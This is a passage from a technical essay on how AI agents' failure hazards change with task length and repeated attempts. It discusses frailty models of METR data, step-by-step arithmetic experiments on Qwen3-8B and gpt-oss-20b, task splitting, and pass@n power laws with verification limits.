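Claude Opus 4.5 has a β of 0.80 in the newer release, the same as in the worked example. Its estimated shift is 0.36 doublings (interval 0.21 to 0.56), which corresponds to a k of about 2.8. On the fitted curves, two runs at its T50 both succeed 45% of the time, compared with 36% under a constant hazard. For Claude Opus 4.6, whose pooled curve is flatter, the figures are 44% and 40%. A difference of a few percentage points in how often both runs succeed can therefore change whether the hazard seems to rise or fall.

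In the older release, part of the result comes from the pooled curves alone. The estimated β was above 1 for 15 of 32 models, including o3 at 1.07 and GPT-5 at 1.11, which implies a rising hazard in the frailty model. But GPT-5's β is only 0.79 in the newer release, which would allow a constant or falling hazard. The conclusion also depends on the choice of curve. A log-logistic curve with a β of 1.11 is as steep at T50 as a Weibull curve with a κ of 0.80, but that Weibull curve is compatible with constant hazards. The two curves lead to different conclusions because the bound on k depends on how the failure rate behaves at very short task lengths, where the curves differ most and METR has too little data to choose between them.

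*The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact*, an anonymous submission to the 2027 ICLR machine-learning conference, independently reached a similar conclusion. According to Zhao, it used METR's repeated runs to estimate the distribution of frailty without assuming a formula for it. After correcting for frailty, it also found Weibull shapes above 1. Both analyses use METR's data and assume that difficulty doesn't change with length, so their agreement doesn't rule out a flaw in the data or the assumption.

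### What the estimates assume

The first assumption is that runs at the same task are independent. METR often launches several runs together, and a server problem could make them all fail. This agreement would be unrelated to the task, but it would make the estimate of k too high. In Zhao's example, a correlation of only 0.1 between runs reduces the estimated shift from 0.5 doublings to 0.37.

This is why Zhao ran a separate analysis on pairs from different batches, counting runs as one batch unless they started more than an hour apart. Three of the five newer frontier models with enough such pairs still had intervals below one doubling. The intervals for the other two, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.6, extended to 1.19 and 1.05, so their estimates also leaned towards a rising hazard but did not establish it.

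Zhao also compared agreement within batches with agreement between them. In the newer release, runs would need a correlation of at least 0.26 for any frontier model's shift to reach one doubling, and the data are consistent with an extra correlation within batches of no more than 0.07. In the older release, the required correlation is 0.57 or more, but the interval for the observed one reaches 0.82, so the data do not rule out a shift of that size. Even in the newer release the test is weak, because in simulations it detected a true excess correlation of 0.1 no more than 13% of the time. Neither check would detect a cause of agreement that persisted from one batch to the next.

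Other assumptions concern which tasks and runs end up in the data. The table gives Zhao's calculations of how much the estimated shift can change when one of these assumptions fails.

| What goes wrong | True shift | Estimated shift |
|---|---|---|
| The number of runs depends on a task's difficulty and length together | 1 | 1.14 or 1.73 |
| The mix of task sources changes with task length | 0.5 | 0.32 or 0.70 |
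| The analyst drops tasks that every model or no model solves | 1 | 1.69 |
| Recorded human times contain random errors | any | 6% or 11% too large |

Random errors in the human times make the hazard appear to rise less steeply than it does, so they don't explain the frontier result. When Zhao corrected for these errors using Barry's estimates of them, the median shift for frontier models fell from 0.52 to 0.43 doublings in the newer release and from 0.39 to 0.34 in the older. This correction is too large if the true times vary around the recorded times, as they would around a group average, and we can't tell from METR's data which kind of error is present.

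The mix of task sources is a more serious concern. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks in the newer release have a human time estimated by an expert, because METR had no valid measurement. Zhao's median shift across models in that release was 0.66 doublings on all tasks, 0.78 on tasks with measured times and 0.98 on tasks with estimated times, although fewer models had enough data for the last figure. If the whole set gives a smaller shift than either part, combining the parts may be creating some of the apparent rise.

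The frontier result in the newer release disappears when the analysis uses only tasks with measured times. This doesn't show that the hazard is constant, because smaller samples produce wider intervals and METR has measured times for very few of its longest tasks. But eight of nine frontier models still had intervals below one doubling when Zhao removed every task longer than four hours, so a shortage of long tasks can't fully explain the disappearance.

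A further check uses sets of three runs. If the frailty model is right, the success rate for three runs should match the single-run curve shifted by 1.58/k doublings. The values of k from pairs and from triples differed significantly for 5 of 20 AI models in the newer release and 3 of 31 in the older. Only one of these eight was a frontier model, so the frailty model describes the frontier models' results reasonably well, at least by this measure.

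### Difficulty that grows with length

The assumption that frailty has the same distribution at every task length matters most, because if it is false, that alone could produce the entire frontier result. Suppose that every task has a constant hazard, but that longer tasks tend to be harder per minute, with the hazard growing as the square root of the task's length. A task four times as long then has eight times the cumulative hazard, and the method gives a k of 1.5 even though the hazard never rises within a task. In general, as the anonymous submission points out, the estimate equals the within-task shape plus the exponent with which difficulty grows with length.

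Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between about 2 and 30 minutes, which gives some reason to doubt the assumption. In the frailty model, each doubling of length multiplies a task's cumulative hazard by the same factor, 2^k, so a single k and a single distribution of frailty would not easily produce a flat stretch.

Even if the hazard does rise within tasks, agents may not be getting worse as they work. In the simplest version of Sourbut's model, no run fails before the first subtask that requires a skill the agent lacks, and every run fails there. Two runs of the same task always end the same way, so the estimated shift is zero and k is infinite. The hazard rises from zero to certain failure at that subtask, but no errors have accumulated and the agent hasn't lost track of anything. The GPT-5 agent's all-or-nothing results on most tasks near its horizon look more like this pattern than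 like a gradual loss of reliability.

Mahendrakar's *Three hazards under one horizon* (2026) argues, in Zhao's account, that the constant-hazard, step-by-step and log-logistic explanations describe different levels of the same data. An agent might have a constant hazard on each task and a falling one across the whole suite. Mahendrakar recommends reporting how success rates from repeated attempts vary between tasks, and building versions of realistic tasks that differ only in length.

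The second recommendation addresses a problem that repeated runs can't solve. k describes what happens during a run only if the prefix assumption also holds, meaning that the first part of a long task is as hard as the same part on its own. Zhao proved that results recorded only at the end of a task can almost never reveal a violation. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of runs on a 24-step task and 60% of runs on a 48-step version that begins with the same steps. A survival curve through both points implies that 80% of runs on the longer version get the first 24 steps right. But the true figure could be only 65%, if the extra material at the start confused the agent.

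If the prefix assumption holds, a quarter of the runs that reach step 24 fail in the second half, and the hazard is slightly higher there than in the first half. Only 8% of them fail if it doesn't hold, which makes the hazard much lower in the second half. The end-of-task results are identical in both cases, so an experimenter has to record whether each run was still correct at step 24 to tell them apart.

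## Experiments that track errors step by step

Zhao tested the prefix assumption with chains of arithmetic in which every step has one right answer. In all four experiments, the models made more mistakes on the same opening steps when those steps belonged to a longer task.

### What a checkpoint adds

If making a task longer also makes its early steps harder, success rates measured at the end of the task fall faster with length, and a steeper survival curve fits them just as well.

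End-of-task results can contradict the prefix assumption in a few other cases. One is when an agent succeeds more often on longer tasks, since it can't finish 48 steps more often than it gets through the first 24. Another can appear when each task is run twice. Suppose an agent always solves half of the 24-step tasks and never solves the rest, but has a 50% chance of solving each 48-step task. Both success rates are 50%, but both runs succeed on 50% of the short tasks and only 25% of the long ones, which no shared survival curve can produce. Neither pattern appears if extra length makes the early steps of every task harder.

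A checkpoint at step 24 measures success on the same steps at both lengths. Under the prefix assumption, the two success rates should match. Comparing the same problem at both lengths is the most sensitive test. If length makes no difference, each problem is as likely to have a higher success rate in the long version as in the short one. Zhao randomly flipped the signs of the differences thousands of times and counted how often the resulting average difference was as large as the real one.

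### Chains of arithmetic at two lengths

Each problem gives a starting number and two lists, a and b. The model has to write out every value of

xₖ = aₖxₖ₋₁ + bₖ

If the current value is 3 and the next list entries are 2 and 1, the next value is 7. A 24-step problem is the first 24 steps of a 48-step problem, with the same numbers.

Zhao drew 100 new problems for each experiment and ran each problem eight times at each length. Three experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, with its reasoning mode on. The fourth used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, which made so few errors in a trial that Zhao doubled the lengths. Zhao wrote down the main tests before each experiment but did not deposit them with an outside registry.

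| Experiment | Model | Shared steps | Accuracy lost in the longer task, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | First 24, in tasks of 24 and 48 | 15.5 (10.7 to 20.1) |
| Replication, same settings | Qwen3-8B | First 24, in tasks of 24 and 48 | 14.0 (9.8 to 18.4) |
| Replication, developer's recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | First 24, in tasks of 24 and 48 | 12.8 (8.3 to 17.6) |
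| Test of causes | Qwen3-8B | First 24, in tasks of 24 and 48 | 9.5 (5.1 to 14.1) |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | First 48, in tasks of 48 and 96 | 31.5 (26.0 to 36.7) |

In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs (87%) got the first 24 steps right in the 24-step task, compared with 573 of 800 (72%) in the 48-step task. The model did worse in the longer task on 65 of the 100 problems, better on 17 and equally well on 18.

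For Qwen3-8B, most of the loss came shortly before step 24. With the recommended settings, task length made no difference to the first six steps. On steps 19 to 24, however, 1.8% of the runs that were still correct went wrong when the task ended at step 24, compared with 13.4% when it continued to step 48.

The prefix assumption therefore fails on this task, in a way that makes the hazard seem to rise more steeply than it does. With the recommended settings, Zhao estimated k as 7.45 from end-of-task results at the two lengths, as one would with METR's data, and as 4.20 from checkpoints within the 48-step runs. The end-of-task estimate was higher in all five such comparisons on Qwen3-8B, although Zhao considers the size of the gap unreliable. If early steps are also harder in METR's longer tasks than in its shorter ones, the high values of k in the reanalysis of METR's runs are too high as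 well.

### Longer lists and more requested steps

The 48-step prompt contains longer lists and also asks for more values. To separate the two effects, Zhao wrote two intermediate prompts, one with lists of 24 entries and one with lists of 48, both with an added instruction to output only the first 24 values. This splits the loss of accuracy into three parts, shown here in percentage points.

| Change to the prompt | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
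|---|---|---|
| Adding the sentence | −3.3 | 3.3 |
| Doubling the lists | 11.5 | 16.9 |
| Requesting twice as many steps and removing the sentence | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| Total (differences due to rounding) | 9.5 | 31.5 |

Doubling the lists accounts for all of Qwen3-8B's loss and about half of gpt-oss-20b's. It added only 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's prompt, far fewer than usually cause trouble with long inputs.

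Requesting more steps had little effect on Qwen3-8B, and that effect was 3.7 points in an earlier experiment. The effect on gpt-oss-20b was clearer. In 69 of the 800 runs at 96 steps, gpt-oss-20b gave no readable answer, which counted as a failure. When Zhao excluded unreadable runs, requesting more steps still lowered the model's score by 8.2 points.

It isn't clear why longer lists reduce accuracy so much. The model may struggle to find the right entry, or it may lose track of its own reasoning, which was 42% longer with the longer lists. Zhao looked for first errors that would result from reading a neighbouring entry. These were common at both lengths (11 of 14 first errors on steps 19 to 24 in the short task and 74 of 100 in the long one), so they didn't settle the question.

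An agent working on a real project may face something similar. A task that takes a person a week often comes with more code and documents than one that takes an hour, and the agent has to deal with them from the start. Nobody has measured whether this makes the opening steps of METR's longer tasks harder.

### The hazard within a single run

Checkpoints can also show how the hazard changes within runs of one length, without the prefix assumption. If the average hazard never rises, the chance of getting all 48 steps right on a given problem is at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. Zhao found that the success rate at step 48 was far below this minimum. In the pilot, it averaged 49.5 percentage points below the average of those squares. Since 72% of the runs were correct at step 24, at most about 22% could have been correct at step 48. The gap was between 52 and 64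 points in the other experiments on Qwen3-8B, and 13 points on gpt-oss-20b.

So for at least some problems, the failure hazard was higher in the second half of the run than in the first. The check doesn't show that this was true of most problems, or that the hazard rose at every step.

The hazard can rise even when no step depends on the one before it. Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B the same calculations as separate expressions, with all the numbers written out. The model got all the answers right in 99.9% of runs with 24 expressions, but was slightly less likely to get the first 24 right when there were 48. For some problems, the hazard was still higher in the second half.

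These experiments are the most direct evidence so far on how the hazard changes within a task, and they contradict the idea that it generally falls. But they cover only two small open models and one kind of arithmetic. The main reasons to expect a falling hazard in an agent's work are that the agent can use tools, test code and learn about an unfamiliar system, and the models in these experiments could do none of these.

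### Larger models and whole answers

Two studies of larger models also found that accuracy falls faster with length than a constant hazard predicts. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, gave models three repetitive tasks: replacing letters, adding long numbers and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Grok 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet, though not every model on every task. The data ruled out a constant error rate per step for all 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed high up to some length and then collapsed. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell to 50% accuracy at 7 letters in one version of the letter task, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so at 344 digits in addition.

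Hou and colleagues compared four curves that allow for such a collapse. The "stretched exponential", another name for the Weibull curve, here with κ above 1, fit best in 14 of the 19 cases.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, proposed a mechanism for this kind of collapse. They suggest that a model pays slight attention to irrelevant tokens, that the resulting noise grows with the length c of the task, and that the model makes a mistake when the noise crosses a threshold. Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate r and a number q of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. In general it involves the incomplete gamma function, but for q = 2 it reduces to

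accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. A constant hazard that gave 98% at length 50 would give 96% at length 100 and 93% at length 200. Treated as a survival curve, the formula has a hazard that rises from almost zero and later falls, as on a log-logistic curve with β above 1.

The formula fitted most results from about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, on eight tasks that included the arithmetic chains Zhao later adapted. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspected the model was using different methods at different lengths, and the formula fitted once the prompt imposed a single method.

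Both studies scored whole answers, so they show that the average error rate per step rose with length, but not which steps went wrong. Errors might be more likely at later steps, or at every step of a longer task. Under the attention explanation, longer inputs would make every step noisier, which is consistent with Zhao's experiments, where longer lists hurt performance.

### Errors that breed errors

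Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, scored each step. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. In each turn of a conversation, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

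When Qwen3 and Gemma3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters answered without reasoning first, their accuracy per turn fell over the conversation. Almost all of these models got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. With a fully correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone lowered accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as more wrong answers were inserted. Much larger models (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct history, but their accuracy also fell when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue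 text tends to continue a record full of errors with more errors.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering held steady at turn 100, even when every earlier answer in their history was wrong. This is compatible with the rising hazard that Zhao found in Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on, because Zhao's task required the model to work through the whole chain in one response. In the dictionary task, the model reasoned afresh about one small step per turn and no longer saw its earlier reasoning.

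Self-conditioning also can't explain a rising hazard of the first error, because before that error the answer contains no errors for the model to copy. It matters more in tasks where an agent can recover from an error, since one error then makes further errors more likely and recovery harder. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. These are rough estimates, because whether a step in such a run was wrong is often a matter of opinion.

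### Different errors in the same run

A model can become less accurate at one part of a task while staying accurate at another. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process 400 records in a row without reasoning. For each record, the model had to increase a counter by one, add two numbers and copy a code, or report that the code had appeared before.

The counter was never wrong in 20 runs on each of two computers, or 16,000 steps in total. Errors in adding and copying stayed at about 0.4% per step, although the data are also consistent with a moderate rise. The hazard of an error in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

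Part of that rise came from the task's design, because codes that reappeared after 150 or 300 records could occur only late in a run, and the model often missed them. It was no worse late in the run at spotting codes from 5 or 40 records earlier. But it also mistook new codes for old ones more often, once in 3,860 chances in the first half and 39 times in 3,740 in the second. After step 173, the hazard of a recognition error was lower for larger models, at 1.3% per step for the 8-billion-parameter model, 0.16% for the 14-billion one and 0.05% for the 32-billion one.

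The counter had been perfect, but it failed in every run when Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record. Performance on adding and copying hardly changed. In another test, Serval added 10 to the counter in one of the model's own earlier answers. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong value and never corrected it. It made each later increase correctly, so every later line of the answer was wrong because of that one error rather than new ones.

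### Splitting a long task

If the hazard falls as a task goes on, splitting the task among several agents seems to be a mistake. Each new agent would start again in the dangerous early phase, and nobody would reach the safer later one. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task, and someone divides the task into n equal pieces for n fresh agents. If the hazard within the task has shape k and each piece behaves like the start of the task, the chance that every piece succeeds is

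2^(−n^(1−k))

| Number of pieces | k = 0.6 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 40% | 50% | 71% |
| 4 | 30% | 50% | 84% |
| 10 | 18% | 50% | 93% |

Hamilton's κ of about 0.6 describes a curve across many tasks and only sets a lower limit on k, but the argument against splitting relies on using it in place of k in this formula. On a pooled curve with a κ of 0.6, the success rate at half of T50 is 63%, and squaring it gives 40%. Squaring assumes the two halves are unrelated, but two halves of an easy task are both likely to be easy. Splitting makes no difference if each task has a constant hazard, and it helps if the hazard rises.

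Zhao tested this on the arithmetic chains by giving Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new 24-step problem, starting from the correct value at step 24. In each block of six steps, between 1.4% and 4.6% of the runs that were still correct went wrong, about the same as in an ordinary 24-step problem. At these rates, 83% to 95% of runs would complete the second half correctly, and if the first half went equally well, both halves would succeed roughly 70% to 90% of the time. In the same experiment, fewer than 40% of the undivided runs could have got all 48 steps right.

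Splitting helped here partly because it halved the lists and removed the model's earlier reasoning, so the gain doesn't show how much of the rising hazard came from the number of steps already taken. The cause matters even to someone who only wants the right answer, because splitting would help less on a task where every piece needs all of the original material.

Splitting a task and recombining the results can also introduce errors. Hou and colleagues had Gemini models split the multiplication of symbol strings into pieces, solve each piece in a separate prompt and combine the results. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the length at which accuracy fell to 50% rose from about 80 symbols to 136 with two pieces and 155 with three. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost much of the benefit when combining the results. Even when it had solved every piece correctly, it combined them correctly only 82% of the time with two pieces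 and 76% with three.

The new agent also needs a correct starting point. Zhao supplied one, but a user would have to verify it. Correcting the value without starting over may not be enough. When irrelevant text had disrupted the counter, Serval gave the model the right value once, just after its first error. In 5 of the 15 runs where this happened, the counter never became correct again, because the model continued from the wrong number in its own earlier answers. Repeating the right value before every record prevented counter errors in all 20 runs.

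## Repeated independent attempts at the same task

A user whose agent has failed can also restart the task with an agent that remembers nothing of the earlier run. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, the completion hazard stays at p, and the miss rate, the probability that the first n attempts all fail, falls exponentially as (1 − p)^n. If p is 20%, the miss rate is 11% after ten attempts and 1.2% after twenty.

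The average miss rate over a benchmark usually falls much more slowly, roughly as a power of n, because benchmarks mix tasks with very different values of p, including many with p close to zero. Researchers measured this pattern in 2024 and explained it within a year.

### Why the average miss rate follows a power law

In the simplest case, p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average miss rate over such tasks is

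∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1)

A share 1/n of the tasks is still unsolved after n − 1 attempts, and a share 1/(n + 1) after n attempts. The completion hazard on attempt n, for a task that has already defeated the agent n − 1 times, is therefore

1 − n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1)

An agent that has failed nine times has a 1 in 11 chance of succeeding on the tenth attempt. The table compares the expected counts for 1,000 tasks with those for 1,000 tasks that all have a p of 50%.

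| Attempt | Unsolved before it | Solved on it | Completion hazard | Unsolved before it if every p is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 1,000 |
| 2 | 500 | 167 | 33% | 500 |
| 3 | 333 | 83 | 25% | 250 |
| 4 | 250 | 50 | 20% | 125 |
| 10 | 100 | 9 | 9% | 2 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 1% | 0 |

The two sets have the same success rate on the first attempt, but after nine attempts the mixed set has 100 unsolved tasks and the uniform set has two. The curve 1/(n + 1) is the log-logistic curve with a slope of 1. Hilton derived the same form for human time, using minutes instead of attempts.

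Other mixtures give other powers of n. After many attempts, almost all the unsolved tasks have a very small p, so only the density of p near zero matters. Suppose that it behaves like A·p^(b−1), where A and b are positive constants. For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), and substituting z = np gives

average miss rate ≈ A ∫₀^∞ e^(−np) p^(b−1) dp = A n^(−b) ∫₀^∞ e^(−z) z^(b−1) dz

The last integral doesn't depend on n, so the average miss rate falls as n^(−b). The pooled completion hazard is close to b/n, so it halves each time the number of attempts doubles.

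The exponent b depends on how many tasks are nearly impossible for the agent. At b = 1, the density is flat near zero, as in the example above. If b is below 1, tasks are concentrated near p = 0, and the miss rate falls more slowly. Halving the miss rate multiplies the total number of attempts needed by 2^(1/b), which is 2 when b = 1 and about 7 when b = 0.35. For a single task, each halving instead takes the same number of additional attempts.

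A power law can't continue forever on a finite benchmark. Once the agent has solved everything else, the miss rate depends on the hardest task it can solve, and falls exponentially with further attempts. If the agent can't solve some of the tasks, the miss rate levels off above zero.

### How researchers found it

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave language models up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem. The problems included formal proofs, competitive programming tasks, and 128 problems each from school and competition mathematics. They also gave a coding agent up to 250 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software bugs and feature requests.

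The gains were large, especially for weak models. Pythia-160M, a tiny model for its time, solved 0.27% of the competition problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. The coding agent, which used DeepSeek-Coder-V2, solved 15.9% of issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. If the agent had had a 15.9% chance on every issue, five attempts would have solved 58% of them, but they solved only about 30%.

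Brown and colleagues fitted the curve

−ln(pass@n) ≈ a·n^(−b)

where pass@n is the share of problems solved within n attempts. When pass@n is close to 1, its negative logarithm is close to the miss rate, so this is again a power law. The fit was good for most models and tasks, though poor for one Llama model on formal proofs. Models from the same family also had curves of similar shape, shifted sideways on a logarithmic axis. A stronger model therefore needed fewer attempts than a weaker one by a roughly constant factor.

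*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) explained the power law by giving each problem its own failure probability, drawn from a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. Fitting this model to Brown and colleagues' data gave a b of about 0.35, so most problems were hard for the AI models tested and a few were extremely hard.

Levi also showed that a quite different model fits the curves well at large n. It assumes that every problem is equally hard but that the attempts become less independent, so each new one counts for less than the one before. As with METR's success rates by task length, the pooled curve alone can't show whether the pattern comes from differences between tasks or from a change within each task.

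Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved that a mixture produces a power law with exponent b if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of success rates p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. In Brown and colleagues' data on Pythia models, the success rates on 128 mathematics problems clustered near zero in this way.

They also found that the miss rate for each problem, plotted separately, fell exponentially. This is weak evidence that attempts are independent, because the usual estimate of pass@n for one problem depends only on how many attempts succeeded, not on their order. The estimated miss rate therefore falls nearly exponentially whenever n is much smaller than the total number of attempts. Comparing separate batches of attempts at the same problems gives better evidence.

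Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, notes that in Brown and colleagues' data, Llama-3-8B had an average success rate of 27% per attempt on 128 competition problems. If the problems were all equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. Calculating from the success rate measured on each problem gives 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of them.

### Estimating pass@n and its slope

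Brown and colleagues estimated pass@n by counting sets of attempts, much as Zhao describes for pass^n. If c of N recorded attempts at a task succeeded, the share of sets of n attempts with at least one success is

pass@n = 1 − C(N − c, n)/C(N, n)

Here C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n attempts from N. The estimate is unbiased because each set of n independent attempts contains no success with probability (1 − p)^n, so the expected fraction of sets without a success is also (1 − p)^n. Substituting the observed success rate c/N for p in 1 − (1 − p)^n gives estimates that are too low on average. For example, after one success in ten attempts, it gives 41% for pass@5, while the unbiased estimate is 50%.

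The unbiased formula can't estimate pass@n for an n larger than N. It also gives zero for any task with no successes, whatever the true p. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore fitted a distribution to the success rates and treated a task with no successes in N attempts as having a p between 0 and 1/N. In tests on artificial data, this method's relative error in estimating the exponent was about a tenth of the error from fitting a straight line to the pass@n curve. The method relies on the distribution keeping the same form in the range where nobody has observed a success.

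Training can change the exponent b. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, measured it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues, before and after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own successful and failed attempts. The base model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, had b = 0.39. A standard training method lowered it to 0.34, because the model learned fastest from tasks it already solved about half the time and nothing from tasks it never solved. Two methods that gave more weight to hard tasks kept b at 0.37 and 0.39.

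Each halving of the miss rate takes 7.7 times as many attempts when b is 0.34, and 5.9 times as many when b is 0.39. The trained model succeeds more often on its first attempt, but its miss rate falls more slowly with retries.

### Spreading attempts over many tasks

The falling hazard matters most to someone who has many tasks and a fixed budget. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using that budget. One is to keep trying each task until the agent solves it before starting the next. The other, called reset-and-discard, is to try every task once, discard the solved ones and repeat with the rest.

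If b is 1 or less, the average number of attempts needed to solve a randomly chosen task is infinite. In the uniform example, it is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, a sum that grows without limit. An agent that retries each task until it succeeds will eventually reach one that uses most of the budget. If b is below 1, the number of tasks this agent solves grows only as the budget to the power b, so when b is 0.35, doubling the budget adds about 27%. If the supply of tasks is unlimited, an agent that tries each task only once solves a number that grows in proportion to the budget.

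Meir and colleagues proved that one attempt per round is the best policy of this kind for any mixture of tasks whose difficulty the user doesn't know in advance. Every failure is evidence that the task is hard, so the agent is less likely to solve a task it has already failed than a new one. With a finite set of tasks, the returns still diminish from round to round, as in the table for the uniform case.

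They tested the policy by replaying recorded attempts in random order. On the GSM8K school mathematics problems, a small Llama model solved 81% in the first round, compared with 34% for the same number of attempts under the other policy. On SWE-bench Lite, using the attempts Brown and colleagues published, reset-and-discard reached the same results with 17 to 36 times fewer attempts. Both comparisons are with an agent that never abandons a task, so a user who already stops after three or four attempts would gain much less.

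Working in rounds also makes b easy to measure. If success rates follow a beta distribution, the number of unsolved tasks at the start of a round, divided by the number solved during it, rises linearly from round to round with slope 1/b. This ratio is the reciprocal of the completion hazard, and in the uniform example it is 2, 3, 4 and so on. For a small Llama model on 164 programming problems, Meir and colleagues estimated b as 0.34 from the first 15 rounds, which matched the value from the pass@n curve.

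### Tasks that an agent never solves

No number of attempts solves a task whose p is exactly zero, so pass@n levels off at 1 − π₀, where π₀ is the share of such tasks (Bay and Yearick, 2026, *When More Sampling Hurts*). Levi's formula includes a similar ceiling. In an extreme case, Brown and colleagues found that all eight Pythia models failed every competitive programming problem in 10,000 attempts at each.

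Agents are far more capable now, but they still fail some tasks even with many attempts. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) gave agents 32 attempts at each of 100 command-line tasks. Tmax-9B, which is small enough to run on a consumer device, solved 55% with one attempt and 84% with 32. The much larger GLM-5.2 went from 73% to 92%. If all tasks had been equally hard, either model would have solved nearly all of them within 32 attempts.

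A run of failures doesn't prove that p is zero. An agent with a 2% chance of success per attempt fails 32 times in a row about half of the time, and 32 failures are reasonably strong evidence only against a p above 9%. But the difference between a small p and zero may not matter to a user who can make only a few more attempts.

Whether a task is impossible also depends on the agent. On one task from a harder set, Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32 attempts while GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26. Some tasks seem to be too hard for nearly every agent. Iyengar compared the results of 175 agent systems on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified and found 26 issues that none of them solved.

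Sometimes every attempt fails because the task itself is faulty. In 10,000 attempts at each of 128 school mathematics problems, Llama-3-70B gave the official answer at least once for every problem except one, whose official answer was wrong.

### Correlated attempts

Attempts can also fail together. If a model's settings make it nearly deterministic, a second attempt mostly repeats the first. *UpSkill* (2026) uses a rule of thumb from survey statistics, in which n attempts with a correlation of ρ between their outcomes are worth

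n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. However large n becomes, this never exceeds 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand attempts would be worth fewer than ten.

Bay and Yearick showed that this formula is exact when used instead to calculate how precisely repeated attempts measure an average success rate. Two attempts at the same problem tend to have the same result because the problem is easy or hard for the model. For Llama-3-8B on 128 competition problems, they estimated a correlation of 0.48, which makes 10,000 attempts at each problem equivalent to about 2.1 independent ones. Together, the attempts at all 128 problems measure the model's average score about as precisely as single attempts at 270 different problems would.

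The same formula greatly underestimates pass@n. It implies that a model with a 27% success rate and the equivalent of 2.1 attempts would solve at most 48% of the problems, but Llama-3-8B solved 98% within 10,000 attempts. Differences in difficulty slow the growth of pass@n but don't stop it as long as every p is above zero.

A true ceiling would require attempts at the same problem to depend on one another in some further way. Bay and Yearick looked for such dependence in five separate sessions. In each session, a small Llama model had made 256 attempts at each of 500 mathematics problems. The model's success rate on a given problem varied between sessions by hardly more than would be expected by chance. The correlation left after accounting for difficulty was 0.0007, which favours Levi's first explanation over the second.

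This result covers one small model answering mathematics questions, with settings that add randomness to its answers. An agent working on a computer may also fail repeatedly because of an outside cause that resetting the task doesn't remove, such as the server problems that could affect METR's runs.

Switching to another model for some of the attempts helps only if that model succeeds where the original one fails. Iyengar found that the success rates of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B were strongly correlated across the competition problems (0.80), and that each model solved 38 of the 128 problems less than 5% of the time. Mixing the two models raised the success rate by 1.6 percentage points, compared with the roughly 5 points it would have added if their failures had been unrelated.

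### Recognising a correct attempt

Pass@n counts a task as solved if any attempt is correct, but to use the correct attempt, a user has to know which one it is. Formal proofs are the easiest case because a proof checker accepts only valid proofs. Most other tasks have no such checker, and the success rate of the selected answers stops rising long before pass@n does. For Llama-3-8B on competition mathematics, Brown and colleagues found that pass@n rose from 83% at 100 attempts to 98% at 10,000. When the selected answer was the most common one, or the one a scoring model rated highest, the success rate rose by about one point at most over the same range, from 40.5% to 41.4%.

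Voting stops improving because more attempts only identify the most common answer more reliably. If that answer is wrong, more attempts make the vote more likely to select it. In Bay and Yearick's data, a correct answer appeared at least once for 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct for only 45%.

An automatic check, such as a set of tests for computer code, does better but can also be fooled. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that unit tests and language models acting as judges both accept some incorrect solutions. A run of retries then has two possible endings. Let a be the chance that an attempt is correct and passes the check, and w the chance that it is wrong and passes. By Iyengar's formula, the probability of ending up with a correct solution within n attempts is

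[a/(a + w)] × [1 − (1 − a − w)^n]

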